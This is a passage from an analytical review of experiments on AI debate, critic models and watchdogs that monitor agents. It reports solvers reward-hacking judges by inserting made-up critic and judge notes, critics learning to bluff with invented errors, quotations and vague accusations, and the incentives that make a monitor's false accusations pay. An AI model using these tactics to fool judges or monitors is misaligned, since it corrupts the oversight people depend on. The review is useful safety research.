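The critic thus recovered about 45% of the accuracy that the solver lost when a judge replaced the true labels. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same question as independent. They give more weight to what happened after the peak. Without a critic, the solver's accuracy fell as training continued, even though its reward kept rising, whereas with a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without true labels cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is more useful than a peak two percentage points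 higher would alone make it.

The decline without a critic happened because the solver had learned to hack the judge. By 30% of the way through training, the solver impersonated the judge or an imaginary critic in about 90% of its solutions. For example, one problem asks in how many orders a secretary, who always types the letter on top of a pile, might type the remaining letters after lunch. The solver answered 128, overlooking, among other things, that the last letter might already have been typed. Its solution included made-up notes from a critic who could find no flaws and a judge who found the logic clean, and the real judge accepted it. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

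A real critic stopped most of this. In one debate, the solver looked for the smallest value of an expression and used a boundary value that the variables can never reach. The critic pointed out, in fewer than 100 words, that the solver's equation has only one real solution at that boundary, but the problem requires three. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed, and rejected the answer. Debate should help in this way, with the critic telling a weaker judge where to look.

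The same critic also attacked correct work. In one problem, the solver had to find when three logarithms form a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous one times a fixed ratio. It found both answers and separately ruled out the case in which the first term is zero. The critic said this check contradicted the rest of the solution. The judge went through the check, found no error, and ruled for the solver. The false accusation failed because the judge could redo the calculation. A judge of an agent's conduct would need a record it could check as thoroughly.

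Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, and by the end it rarely did. Its default instructions called it an "Honest Broker" and told it that its "primary duty is to the truth, not to winning at any cost". Another version told it to give the strongest evidence against the solution and never to suggest that it was correct. After training, critics with either set of instructions behaved the same way. A critic that the team trained separately on true labels learned to classify solutions reasonably well, so these critics were not simply unable to recognise good work.

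The judge rejected most of the false accusations, but the critic did not become honest. Quibbles over a problem's wording, for instance, rarely won a majority of the eight votes, but they sometimes won a few, which was enough to keep the critic making false accusations.

The judge remained reliable only because the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every question, because the judge tended to find long arguments convincing. The solver's accuracy then collapsed, as Kenton and colleagues report in their post. This fits the calculation above, in which the margin is zero and the solver has nothing to learn from once the judge rejects right and wrong solutions equally often. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words prevented the collapse. At 150 words the critic grew more aggressive, used bold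 type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated, but the solver's accuracy remained stable.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless something restrains them. They also acknowledge that a word limit can prevent a critic from properly explaining a subtle error. This could be a bigger problem for a watchdog, which could describe the disabled refund test in 100 words but would struggle to fit in an accusation that depends on twenty small actions over several days.

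### Why one team saw more hacking and the other less

The two results seem contradictory partly because the teams use similar terms for different things. Kenton and colleagues reduced reward hacking by the solver, which learns to get wrong answers accepted when there is no critic. Wells and colleagues observed judge hacking by the critic, which led the judge to reject correct answers. Adding a critic can reduce the first problem and create the second. The teams also use different baselines. Kenton and colleagues compare their judge with one that a lone solver has already learned to fool, whereas Wells and colleagues compare theirs with its own performance early in training.

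Some disagreement remains, because the DeepMind judge kept its ability to tell right from wrong solutions for most of training and the Llama judge did not. Kenton and colleagues suggest that Wells's questions were too easy. Before training, the Qwen model could already solve most of them and judge most solutions to them. Kenton and colleagues think Wells and colleagues therefore limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) to leave it some room to improve.

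Easy questions also reduce the reward a critic can get from honest criticism. With a perfect judge, an honest critic's average reward equals the share of solutions that are wrong. The DeepMind solver was wrong about a third of the time at the start and a quarter of the time at its peak, so a critic could get a fair amount of reward by finding real errors. If a solver is right 95% of the time, honest criticism earns at most 0.05 on average, and nearly all the other reward available to a critic has to come from attacking correct work. As training improves the solver, the reward for honest criticism gradually shrinks.

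Elasky and colleagues found a related condition in experiments on code and logic puzzles. Debate made the judge more accurate only when the critic was better at classifying solutions than the judge was after hearing the solver alone. It raised the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, by 7 to 16 percentage points in three pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The critics were untrained, so they had no chance to learn to exploit the judge, but the condition helps explain Wells's runs with the Qwen judge, where a critic had almost nothing true to add and could still learn to mislead.

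The word limits probably account for much of the remaining difference. At the usual estimate of three-quarters of a word per token, 768 tokens is roughly 575 words, and Wells's critic could write that much twice in four-turn debates. The longest DeepMind limit was 150 words. In early runs without any limit, Kenton and colleagues saw the same problem as Wells and colleagues, but it was more severe because their solver got worse as well.

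Wells's two explanations, that the critic speaks last and that its reward contains nothing for honesty, cannot be sufficient, because both were also true in the main DeepMind experiment, where the judge's performance held. They explain why a critic attacks correct solutions, but whether the judge accepts the attacks depends on the judge and on how much room the critic has to argue. Because the experiments differ in models, questions, judges and length limits, we cannot tell how much each of these contributed. The same danger may exist under other debate rules. In a much smaller experiment, described in *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained one-billion-parameter models on a different form of debate and also saw them settle into strategies that exploited weaknesses in the other side.

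If this account is right, a watchdog in ordinary use has a stronger incentive to bluff than Wells's critic. In the running example, only one session in a thousand is dangerous. An honest watchdog that earned 1 − r would therefore average at most 0.001 per session, compared with 0.125 for a bluff that sways one vote in eight. Developers can narrow this gap by planting dangerous cases in training, but they would have to keep planting new ones as the accused learns to avoid them.

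### CriticGPT and the cost of thoroughness

Critics invented faults before anyone trained them to defeat a solver. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to review code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, described each one, and rated several critiques of the altered program. Training rewarded CriticGPT for critiques the contractors would rate highly. It caught more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors reviewing code alone. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

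The critiques that caught the most bugs also contained the most invented ones. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include both the real bug and something false or trivial. Suppose, for illustration, that each claim independently has a 10% chance of identifying the bug and a 20% chance of being invented. A critique with five claims then has a 41% chance of catching the bug and a 67% chance of containing at least one invention. If the code has no bug, the extra claims only increase the chance of an invention.

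McAleese and colleagues could choose a point on this trade-off without retraining the model. Their method generated 28 candidate critiques, scored each one, and added a bonus for every passage the critique flagged. A larger bonus produced more thorough critiques with more spurious claims. They did not know which setting would be best for training other models. Contractors who worked from CriticGPT's drafts and deleted some of the comments produced fewer invented bugs than the model did alone.

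Reinforcement learning can make a critic more cautious or more aggressive, depending on the reward. It made the critics in the 2026 experiments more aggressive, but CriticGPT became more cautious than ordinary ChatGPT before the researchers added the search for longer critiques. A larger share of its claims were true, though it could miss more of the problems. CriticGPT's raters knew which bug they had inserted and were instructed to favour accurate, concise critiques without trivial complaints. An invented bug could therefore lower its reward, whereas a critic under the 1 − r rule loses nothing by inventing one. The models and tasks differ too much for a controlled comparison, but the contrast is consistent with the threshold formula.

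Thoroughness had benefits. McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a human reviewer had rated as flawless. When it reported a problem, a second reviewer who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Some of the difference may come from reviewers believing false critiques, since they had no inserted bug to compare against. Even so, a critic that never risked a false alarm would presumably have missed many of the real errors.

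*Critique-RL* (2025) later measured the same tension during training. In its setup, a critic comments on an answer and another model revises it. The critic's reward depends indirectly on how the revision turns out, so the two models are not opponents. Critics trained this way got better at recognising either wrong answers or correct ones, but worse at recognising the other kind. An extra reward for fixing wrong answers made the critic's suggestions more aggressive and raised the risk that correct answers would be revised into wrong ones.

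Opposed rewards are therefore only one cause of false accusations. Under any reward, a critic that has to find faults faces a trade-off between missing real faults and inventing false ones. The rule that gives the critic 1 − r worsens this problem because it doesn't penalize invented faults.

### If only the solver is deployed, does it matter that the critic lies?

Kenton and colleagues accept that their critic may lie, because they discard its output and deploy only the solver. They want each solution to face the strongest attack available, and compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney who argues the client's case regardless of guilt. The comparison is a little generous, because attorneys may not knowingly present false evidence. Kenton and colleagues also say that their critics fell short of this ideal, since many critiques relied on capital letters and announcements of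 a catastrophic flaw.

The argument is well supported as a defence of training solvers. Wells's solver kept improving while the critic misled the judge more and more often. In another DeepMind experiment, Kenton and colleagues instructed the critic to lead a deliberately weakened judge to the wrong conclusion. At first the critic was vague and often missed obvious errors, but later in training it frequently invented arithmetic errors, and the judge's verdicts got worse. The reward did not correct the instruction to lie, even though it had overridden an instruction to be honest. Even so, the solver reached about the same peak accuracy as it did against a critic with ordinary instructions.

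However, training can tolerate a lying critic only within limits. The collapse without word limits shows that enough successful lying ruins the solver too. Random false accusations weaken the training signal, while consistent ones train the solver to do the wrong thing. For example, if critics found that judges always believe false complaints about short proofs, solvers would learn to pad their proofs.

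It is also unclear whether the solver needs a critic that has learned to win. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this in 2026 without training any models. It generated 50 solutions to each of 28 coding, puzzle and proof questions, and 50 critiques of each solution, then simulated training by favouring the solutions and critiques that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate, but favouring the most successful critiques over ordinary ones made almost no further difference. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, using an untrained critic worked no better than using none, and they concluded that solver and critic must learn together.

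These results may be compatible. Selecting from a few dozen samples is much weaker than reinforcement learning, and a trained critic might become useful only after the solver has learned to get past an untrained one. Arcadia Alignment also did not test honest critics, because its instructions forbade every critic to concede, even when the solution was correct. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that a critic has to become more persuasive, but it does not show that an honest critic would do as well.

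One of its examples shows what selection for winning can favour. In the problem, a walker starts at the centre of a star-shaped network with several arms and moves at random. The solver had to find the average number of steps the walker needs to visit every point, and gave a wrong formula. A weak critique tried several cases and claimed that the formula happened to be right in each, and the judge gave the solver a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique looked at two arms of length one, where the formula gives 6, and said that the true answer was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

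Arcadia Alignment counts this as a successful counterexample, and the formula does fail there. But the true answer is 5, because the walker takes one step to reach the first tip, one to return, and three more on average to reach the other tip. The critique won even though its own calculation was wrong. That is good enough for training a solver, which loses reward for a wrong formula either way, but an engineer who relied on the critique to repair the formula would still have a wrong number.

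In the DeepMind experiment, the critic and the solver are the same model, so discarding the critic's text does not remove what the model learned while writing it. The deployed solver has therefore practised arguing against solutions that it may have recognised as correct. Nothing in the results suggests that this made its own solutions less honest; they contained fewer tricks than those of the solver trained without a critic. But Kenton and colleagues mainly measured the accuracy of final answers and of the judge's verdicts, and they leave the effect of debate training on deception to future work. Using separate models would avoid the problem but require more memory.

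None of this makes the argument work for a watchdog, because the developer wants the accusations themselves. The invented judge that rejected 95% of wrong solutions and 80% of correct ones could still train a solver. But if a watchdog accused the agent in all 10,000 sessions and a judge upheld accusations at those rates, it would uphold about 9 or 10 true accusations and 7,992 false ones, so only about one upheld accusation in 840 would be true. In training, small differences between thousands of rewards add up, but a person who receives one of these accusations has to decide what to do about that one.

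Kenton and colleagues suggest a use in which the critic's words would matter. They propose training models for debate, then sometimes running the full debate after deployment to catch misbehaviour by models that may already be misaligned. The critic would then be a watchdog. Their stable judge rejected most bluffs, which is encouraging for this plan, but they tested it where a quarter or more of the solutions were wrong. Suppose that a watchdog contested nearly all of 10,000 sessions, as the late-stage critics contested nearly every solution, and that the judge rejected 99% of its false accusations. If half of the sessions were dangerous, the judge would uphold about 50 false accusations and up to 5,000 true ones. If only ten were dangerous, it would uphold about 100 false accusations and at most ten true ones.

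## Does a rebuttal filter out false accusations?

A rebuttal lets an innocent agent explain itself, but it gives a guilty agent the same chance. It filters out false accusations only if the judge, having heard both sides, upholds true ones more often. The survival rates s1 and s0 measure this difference, and Bayes' rule converts them into a change in the odds of guilt:

odds after the judge upholds the accusation = odds before × (s1 / s0).

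The odds are the probability that an accusation is true divided by the probability that it is false. In the 10,000-session example, 9 accusations are true and 100 are false, so the odds start at 9 to 100. Upholding an accusation multiplies its odds by s1/s0. With s1 = 0.9 and s0 = 0.2, that is 4.5, which raises the odds to about 40 to 100, or a 29% chance of guilt. Rejecting it multiplies the odds by (1 − s1)/(1 − s0), which is one eighth here and lowers the chance of guilt to about 1%. If s1 and s0 are equal, both multipliers are 1 and the verdict provides no information about guilt.

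A multiplier of 4.5 is modest when dangerous sessions are rare. The multiplier would have to be 100 for nine in ten upheld accusations to be true. With s1 at 0.9, the judge could then uphold at most 0.9% of false accusations.

A rebuttal can also defeat many accusations without improving the verdicts. Suppose that accused agents learn to defend themselves so fluently that both survival rates halve, to 0.45 for true accusations and 0.1 for false ones. The judge now upholds half as many false accusations, but the multiplier is still 4.5, so an upheld accusation is no more likely to be true than before. The judge also rejects 55% of true accusations, up from 10%. The margin between the two rates, which determines how much the accused can learn from its reward, falls from 0.7 to 0.35. A fair test of rebuttal therefore has to measure its effect on true and false accusations separately, but the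 experiments so far mostly report combined scores.

A rebuttal might also discourage false accusations by lowering s0. It would not do so under the 1 − r rule, because a watchdog loses almost nothing under that rule when a false accusation fails.

### A judge with no time to think

Kenton and colleagues found that adding a rebuttal to training helped when the judge could do little reasoning of its own. They weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than fifty words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems unaided. They then trained solvers against this judge with no critic, with a critic, and with a critic followed by the solver's rebuttal. The judge's verdicts were most reliable with the rebuttal and least reliable with no critic, and the solver's accuracy on held-back questions followed the same order. With the rebuttal, the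 solver was nearly as accurate as in the main experiment, where an unweakened judge read a solution and a critique. Preliminary runs with the unweakened judge showed no gain from a rebuttal, which Kenton and colleagues attribute to the judge already performing well without one.

Against the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed by making up quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question, and it used bold type and capitals for emphasis. Nearly all of its valid criticisms were about copying mistakes. These tactics easily swayed the judge when there was no rebuttal. With a rebuttal, the critic behaved in much the same way, but the judge wrote short verdicts focused on the mathematics.

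An invented quotation is easy to rebut, because the judge can look at the solution and see that the words are not there. A watchdog that misquoted a session record could be rebutted the same way. But besides correcting the critic, the solver learned to write in bold and capitals, as the critic had, and used accusatory language against it. The solver was told to argue as hard as it could against the critique, and a successful rebuttal earned the same reward whether the solution was right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues tentatively count the better verdicts in favour of extra turns, but they say that neither the critiques nor the rebuttals were what they had hoped for.

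In one published debate, the solver correctly finds two numbers x and y such that y = ¾x and x^y = y^x. The critic asks the judge to look carefully at the solver's analysis of a derivative but doesn't name an error. The solver replies that the derivative is standard and correct, and the judge rules in the solver's favour.

The judge might have reached the right verdict without this rebuttal, although Kenton and colleagues present it as what enabled a weak judge to do so. The answer doesn't depend on the derivative, because substituting y = 3x/4 into the equation gives x = (4/3)⁴ directly, but the rebuttal doesn't mention this. In a verdict of only a few sentences, the judge confirms the final numbers and says that the critique offers no valid challenge to them. Comparing whole training runs gives better evidence, but the published score combines both kinds of error, so we can't tell how much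 of the improvement came from rejecting false accusations.

### Critics that are free to agree

Elasky and colleagues found no measurable benefit from rebuttals in models they had not trained for debate. Their critic first decided whether it agreed with the proposer's solution, and then both sides argued for their positions over two rounds. For comparison, a judge heard only the proposer defend its solution. The table shows how the judge's macro-F1 changed when a critic took part, and how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was correct.

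| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

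The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance. The first gain depends partly on the judge's instructions and shrinks to 7.3 points when they are simpler.

As the previous section noted, debate helped only where the critic could classify solutions better than the judge. Elasky and colleagues add that the judge must also treat what the critic says as a claim to check. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the judges checked much less once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise its objection as if it were testimony. A human judge with a long queue of accusations might do the same.

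Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a hypothesis, since it rests on five pairings. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in the other two, so it is unclear whether one alone would be enough. The three successful pairings also used the most capable models, and two of those pairings worked on a different task from the unsuccessful ones.

The researchers tested the rebuttals by removing them and letting the judge decide after the critic's opening statement. In the three successful pairings, 94–99% of verdicts stayed the same. The judge's scores did not measurably change, so the critic's opening statement had already produced all of the improvement.

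This may be because the critics made few false accusations for a rebuttal to answer. When they were wrong, they had usually approved a bad solution, especially on the grid puzzles. In the successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's, so the judge was in effect adopting the critic's opinion after checking it. That works well when the critic aims for accuracy, but it would fail badly with a critic that had learned to condemn almost everything, as the trained critics in the previous section did.

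In the runs without a critic, judges became more willing to accept wrong solutions as well as right ones when a proposer defended its solution, including on the grid puzzles. An accused agent's rebuttal is also a self-defence, so it carries a similar risk and could lower s1 along with s0. An opposing watchdog should limit this risk, but only if the judge checks the defence as carefully as the accusation.

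### Rebuttals about programs and proofs

Arcadia Alignment extended its selection experiment from the previous section by generating 20 rebuttals to each critique. This brought the total to more than 50,000 pieces of text per question, at a cost of about $500. The judge was asked whether the solution was correct and answered only "yes" or "no", and the researchers used the probability it gave to "yes" as the solver's chance of winning. They then measured how often the solutions that did best with the judge were correct.

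Adding a rebuttal made the selected solutions more accurate on programming questions and grid puzzles. On proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, adding a rebuttal made the selected solutions less accurate and the judge more likely to side with the solver. The rebuttals evidently persuaded the judge to accept proofs that didn't work.

A likely explanation is that some rebuttals are easier to check than others. If a critic says that a program fails on a certain input, the solver can trace the program on that input line by line, as Arcadia Alignment's instructions told it to, and the judge can follow the arithmetic. In a dispute over a Lean proof, the solver may only assert that a command completes a step, and the judge can't verify this without running the proof checker, which this judge didn't have. In the invoice dispute, a claim that the refund test failed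 before the agent's first edit is easy to check if the record contains that run, but a claim that the payment service is often unreachable may not be.

Generating many rebuttals and choosing the most persuasive gave no clear benefit over using an ordinary one. In a follow-up posted under the results, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques and rebuttals improved accuracy considerably, while selecting the most effective ones usually made little further difference. For a watchdog debate, this suggests asking the accused for several independent rebuttals and averaging the judge's scores, so that the result depends less on how well it phrases one reply.

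The experiment is limited evidence about false accusations. The researchers chose questions that the solver usually got wrong, though 30 questions picked more randomly gave broadly similar results. They also measured which solutions did best, not how often the judge upheld true and false critiques. The debaters had no private reasoning, so a critic often announced several faults and withdrew them before finding a real one. Arcadia Alignment notes that by then the judge was very suspicious. False accusations can therefore also lower s1, because a judge who has just heard several may not believe a true one that follows.

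### Why the results differ

Training may explain part of the difference but not all of it, since Arcadia Alignment trained no models and still found that rebuttals helped on two of three kinds of task. Elasky and colleagues note that they measured only the immediate effect on verdicts, and that speeches that change no verdict might still be useful in training. Arcadia Alignment's selection also favours solutions that fool the judge, as training does, so there may have been more misleading material for its rebuttals to address.

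Whether the critic is allowed to agree seems to matter more. Elasky and colleagues' critics could approve a correct solution and often did. Arcadia Alignment forbade its critics to concede, so every correct solution in that experiment drew a false accusation, and the rebuttals had many more to filter out. But in Kenton and colleagues' main setup, the trained critics also attacked nearly every solution, and rebuttals still gave no advantage. The unweakened judge was already rejecting most of the false accusations without them.

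Together, these results suggest that a rebuttal is useful when there are false accusations to answer and the judge would otherwise believe them. Kenton and colleagues provide the best evidence for the second condition, because they compared judges of different strength under the same kind of training. Their comparison is not conclusive, since the result for the unweakened judge comes from preliminary runs.

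But a rebuttal does not always help a weak judge. Kenton and colleagues used a fairly capable model without letting it reason first, so the rebuttal could supply some of the missing reasoning. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the judges that gained nothing were able to reason but often failed to check the debaters' claims, so further speeches only gave them more to summarise. A rebuttal can still help a judge that has time to reason. When Arcadia Alignment let its judge reason at length about the programming questions, the extra rounds of debate still provided more useful information than the judge's own reasoning did.

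The results on Lean proofs indicate that the judge must also be able to check the rebuttal. That may be the hardest condition for a watchdog debate to meet. A mathematical solution is fully written out, but an agent's reason for disabling a test is not, and the agent has the most to gain from inventing one.

A direct test would have the same judges evaluate the same solutions with and without a rebuttal, using both critics that may concede and critics that may not, and would report s1 and s0 for each combination. None of these teams ran this test. To learn about watchdogs, researchers would also have to repeat the test with records of agents' conduct, including sessions in which a harmless agent did something that looks suspicious.

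### Who speaks last?

Adding a rebuttal also changes who speaks last. In Kenton and colleagues' shorter debates the critic spoke last, and in the longer ones the solver did. Some of the improvement with the weakened judge may therefore have come from the critic no longer speaking last, regardless of what the rebuttal said. In Wells and colleagues' four-turn debates, the critic spoke again after the rebuttal, and the judge's verdicts still got worse. The two studies also used different models and statement lengths, so this is only a hint that the order matters.

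The last speaker may have an advantage because nobody can answer its final claims and because those claims are freshest in the judge's mind. Kenton and colleagues told their judge to ignore who spoke last, which may reduce the second effect but not the first. In the invoice dispute, a watchdog speaking last could claim that the agent had faked the connection error, while the accused, if it spoke last, could claim that a manager had approved the change by telephone. Either claim might be true, but the other side couldn't respond to it.

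When the accused speaks last instead of the watchdog, the judge upholds fewer false accusations but misses more threats. Suppose, with invented figures, that the judge upholds 95% of true accusations and 35% of false ones when the watchdog speaks last, but 80% and 15% when the accused does. Out of 9 true and 100 false accusations, letting the accused speak last would spare 20 innocent agents and miss one or two more threats. That might be worthwhile if an upheld accusation shuts an agent down, but not if it only prompts a short investigation.

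Elasky and colleagues avoided choosing who speaks last by having both sides write their statements for each round at the same time. Each side could read everything from earlier rounds but not what its opponent was writing. If the final statements of a watchdog debate are simultaneous, neither side can read the other's last argument and answer it without facing a reply.

Simultaneous statements make the order fair, but either side can save a new falsehood for the final round. The back-stab that Wells's critics learned would still work, because the critic doesn't need to see the solver's closing statement first. The rules could forbid new factual claims in the final round, or give the other side one more reply whenever a new claim appears. Either rule would require the judge to recognise new claims, which should be easier than deciding whether they are true.

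The judge must still read one of the two statements first. A developer can show both statements to separate copies of an AI judge in opposite orders and compare the verdicts. If the verdict changes with the order, neither verdict is a good basis for action.

### Judges that commit to an answer first

Debaters can mislead a judge only if it relies on what they say, so another approach is to have the judge form its own view before it hears them. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small Qwen model on grade-school mathematics problems, using the model's own verdicts as the reward. Zhou limited the model's reasoning when it answered, which kept its accuracy low. The model learned to make its wrong answers more convincing. Over training, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

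Zhou then gave the judge different instructions. When told to recompute the answer independently, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers in a test on 128 problems. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could see the proposed answer the whole time. The judge solved 93% of the problems when working alone.

A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so its rate of false acceptance cannot be higher than its own error rate, which was 7% here. The judge that Zhou told to recompute went far over this limit, so the proposed answer must have been influencing its calculation. A panel of three models from different companies still accepted 55% of the wrong answers on the full set of test problems, even though all three had to agree.

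Zhou's experiment concerns judges that approve bad answers, and it did not test debates. The closest parallel in a watchdog debate is a judge that believes a guilty agent's excuse. A false accusation could presumably mislead a judge in the same way, if the judge reads the session record with the watchdog's conclusion already in mind. The equivalent safeguard would be to have the judge examine the record and write a verdict before reading the accusation.

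However, the judge would need to be able to reach a good verdict alone. In a further experiment on programming problems, Zhou found that committing to their own solutions first helped the larger judges but made the smallest one worse, because most of its solutions were wrong. Developers want watchdogs for cases a judge cannot assess unaided, such as one disabled test among thousands of log entries.

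Agreement is also weaker evidence of a correct answer when there are only two possible verdicts. Two people who make different mistakes in a calculation will rarely get the same wrong number, so agreement on a number is good evidence that it is right. But a watchdog and a judge who both wrongly decide that an agent was dangerous will give the same verdict, even if they made different mistakes.

Because the base rate is low, a judge that wrote "harmless" for all 10,000 sessions would be right 99.9% of the time. If it then upheld only accusations that matched its first verdict, it would reject every accusation, true or false. An accusation is meant to change the judge's mind about a session that seemed harmless, and strictly holding the judge to its first verdict would prevent that.

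A judge might still commit to answers on narrower, factual questions. In the invoice dispute, it could check the record to see whether the refund test passed before the agent's first edit, and only then read each side's interpretation of the result. Whether the agent had a good enough reason to disable the test has no definite answer, but the judge could write down in advance which reasons would be good enough. Zhou mentions written criteria and tests that a computer can run as possible ways to extend the method beyond exact answers, but leaves them to future work.

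Someone would also have to choose the questions. A watchdog rewarded for winning could ask only whether the agent edited the test file after the test failed, and the true answer is yes whether the agent is guilty or innocent. The accused agent would need to be able to add its own questions, such as whether the test was already failing when the agent started work.

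## Do these rewards favour vague accusations?

Checking facts can expose a false accusation only if the accusation depends on a fact. A watchdog that has found nothing wrong may therefore do better with an accusation too vague to check, if the judge upholds such accusations often enough.

In the invoice dispute, a specific accusation might be that the agent edited line 40 of the refund test file so that the test no longer runs, and that the program now pays some refunds twice without any test reporting it. The accused can answer each point, and anyone can open the file or run the test. A vague accusation might be that the agent's handling of the tests raises serious concerns about the integrity of its work. The accused could explain the connection error, but the watchdog never said that this error was its concern. To clear itself, the accused would have to defend everything it did with the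 tests, just as the honest side in Kovařík and Carey's unfair question has to establish every item on a list.

### What a vague accusation earns

Keep R = L = 1, and suppose that the judge upholds a specific accusation 90% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Suppose also that it upholds a vague accusation 60% of the time either way, because nothing in the accusation helps it tell the two cases apart. These figures are invented. The watchdog's average rewards are then:

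| | Agent is innocent | Agent is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 |
| Vague accusation | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Specific accusation | −0.6 | +0.8 |

The vague accusation always beats silence, even when the watchdog knows that the agent is innocent. A specific accusation does better still, but only if the watchdog is confident enough. If v is the rate at which the judge upholds vague accusations, the watchdog gains by being specific when

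p > (v − s0) / (s1 − s0),

which is (0.6 − 0.2)/0.7, or about 0.57. Below that, the watchdog does best to be vague.

Suppose such a watchdog recognised all ten dangerous sessions among the 10,000 and accused those agents specifically. It would also make vague accusations in the other 9,990, and the judge would uphold about 5,994 of those accusations. These verdicts would also be uninformative, because the two survival rates are equal.

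R and L do not appear in the formula, so a larger fine does not make the watchdog prefer specific accusations to vague ones. It can only make silence better than both. With v at 0.6, a fine above 1.5 times R makes vague accusations worse than silence. But if the watchdog finds a tone that makes vague accusations win 80% of the time, the fine has to exceed four times R, and then even a specific accusation is worth making only when p is above 0.86. A fine large enough to deter vague accusations therefore also deters some well-founded specific ones. The 1 − r rule has no fine, so a critic facing a correct solution does best with whichever kind of attack wins more votes.

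### Should the judge treat vagueness as weakness?

A judge that knew all this would uphold fewer than 60% of vague accusations, because it would infer that a watchdog with a file and a line number would have named them. The economists Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman each published a similar argument in 1981 about sellers who can choose what to disclose.

Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 5. The seller knows the quality and can prove it or say nothing, but cannot lie. If buyers assume a silent seller's product is average, a 3, sellers with a 4 or a 5 will prove their quality. The remaining silent sellers have products from 1 to 3, with an average of 2, so those with a 3 gain by proving their quality too. The average among the silent then falls to 1.5, and those with a 2 disclose theirs as well. Only sellers with the worst product stay silent,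 and buyers who follow the reasoning treat silence as proof of the lowest quality.

Applied to accusations, the argument implies that watchdogs with strong evidence will present it, so judges will distrust accusations without it and v will fall. If R = L = 1, staying silent has a higher expected reward than making a vague accusation once v is below one half.

This works only if the judge knows that the watchdog would benefit from a conviction and could have given details if it had any. The watchdog must also lose little by giving details, and the evidence must be impossible to fake. The economic argument assumes that sellers cannot lie, but a watchdog can invent a specific accusation, so a judge that rewards detail for its own sake will lead the watchdog to make it up.

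People do not reliably follow the reasoning either. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested it in a simple game in which senders had private information and receivers had to act on what the senders told them. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of what was withheld. Senders predicted the receivers' behaviour accurately on average, and how much they withheld depended closely on those predictions. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence".

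These receivers were people who faced missing information, not AI judges who faced vague accusations. But their dependence on feedback matters for debate training, where the watchdog gets feedback after every verdict and the judge usually gets none. The judges in the 2026 mathematics experiments never changed during training, while the critics could learn how much vagueness the judges would tolerate. Developers could reduce this imbalance by adding cases with known answers and telling the judge whether its verdicts on vague accusations were right. That feedback would be hard to get after deployment, because vague accusations are hard to disprove.

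An easier step is to warn the judge. Kenton and colleagues told their judge to assess the critique critically because the critic had instructions to find flaws "even if the solution is correct". This warning tells the judge the first thing that the economic argument requires it to know. They did not compare judges with and without the warning, so its effect is unclear.

### Why an honest watchdog may be vague

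Rejecting every vague accusation would also mean rejecting some honest ones. A watchdog may see the commands an agent ran but not the customer files it opened, or its word limit may be too short to explain a complicated accusation. It may also recognise a bad pattern from experience without being able to say what gave it away, as an accountant might distrust a set of books before finding the false entry.

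Suppose that the watchdog can give details in only six of the ten dangerous sessions. A judge that rejects all vague accusations will miss the other four. A judge that upholds 60% of vague accusations will catch two or three of those four, but will also uphold nearly 6,000 false accusations if the watchdog bluffs in every safe session. When danger is this rare, the stricter judge has the better policy for verdicts.

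An honest watchdog can reduce the problem by saying exactly what it could not see. For example, it might report, "The agent opened a customer file at entry 212, and I have no access to the contents." This accusation is incomplete, but the judge can confirm both parts of it and ask somebody with access to look. By checking the watchdog's access, the judge can also learn whether it left the detail out by choice.

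### What trained critics do

The critics in the main experiment by Kenton and colleagues settled on two strategies. One was to point out steps the solver had skipped or claims it had not justified, which the judge found convincing. The other was to quibble over the problem's wording, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers.

The first strategy can also be vague, though less obviously. The judge had to rule on the solver's final answer, which can still be right when the solution is missing a step. A critic that points to a specific gap without showing that it changes the answer is vague about the gap's effect. In the false accusation about logarithms described earlier, the critic complained that the solver had not proved that its two values of x were the only ones, but it never offered a third value, which would have shown that the answer was wrong.

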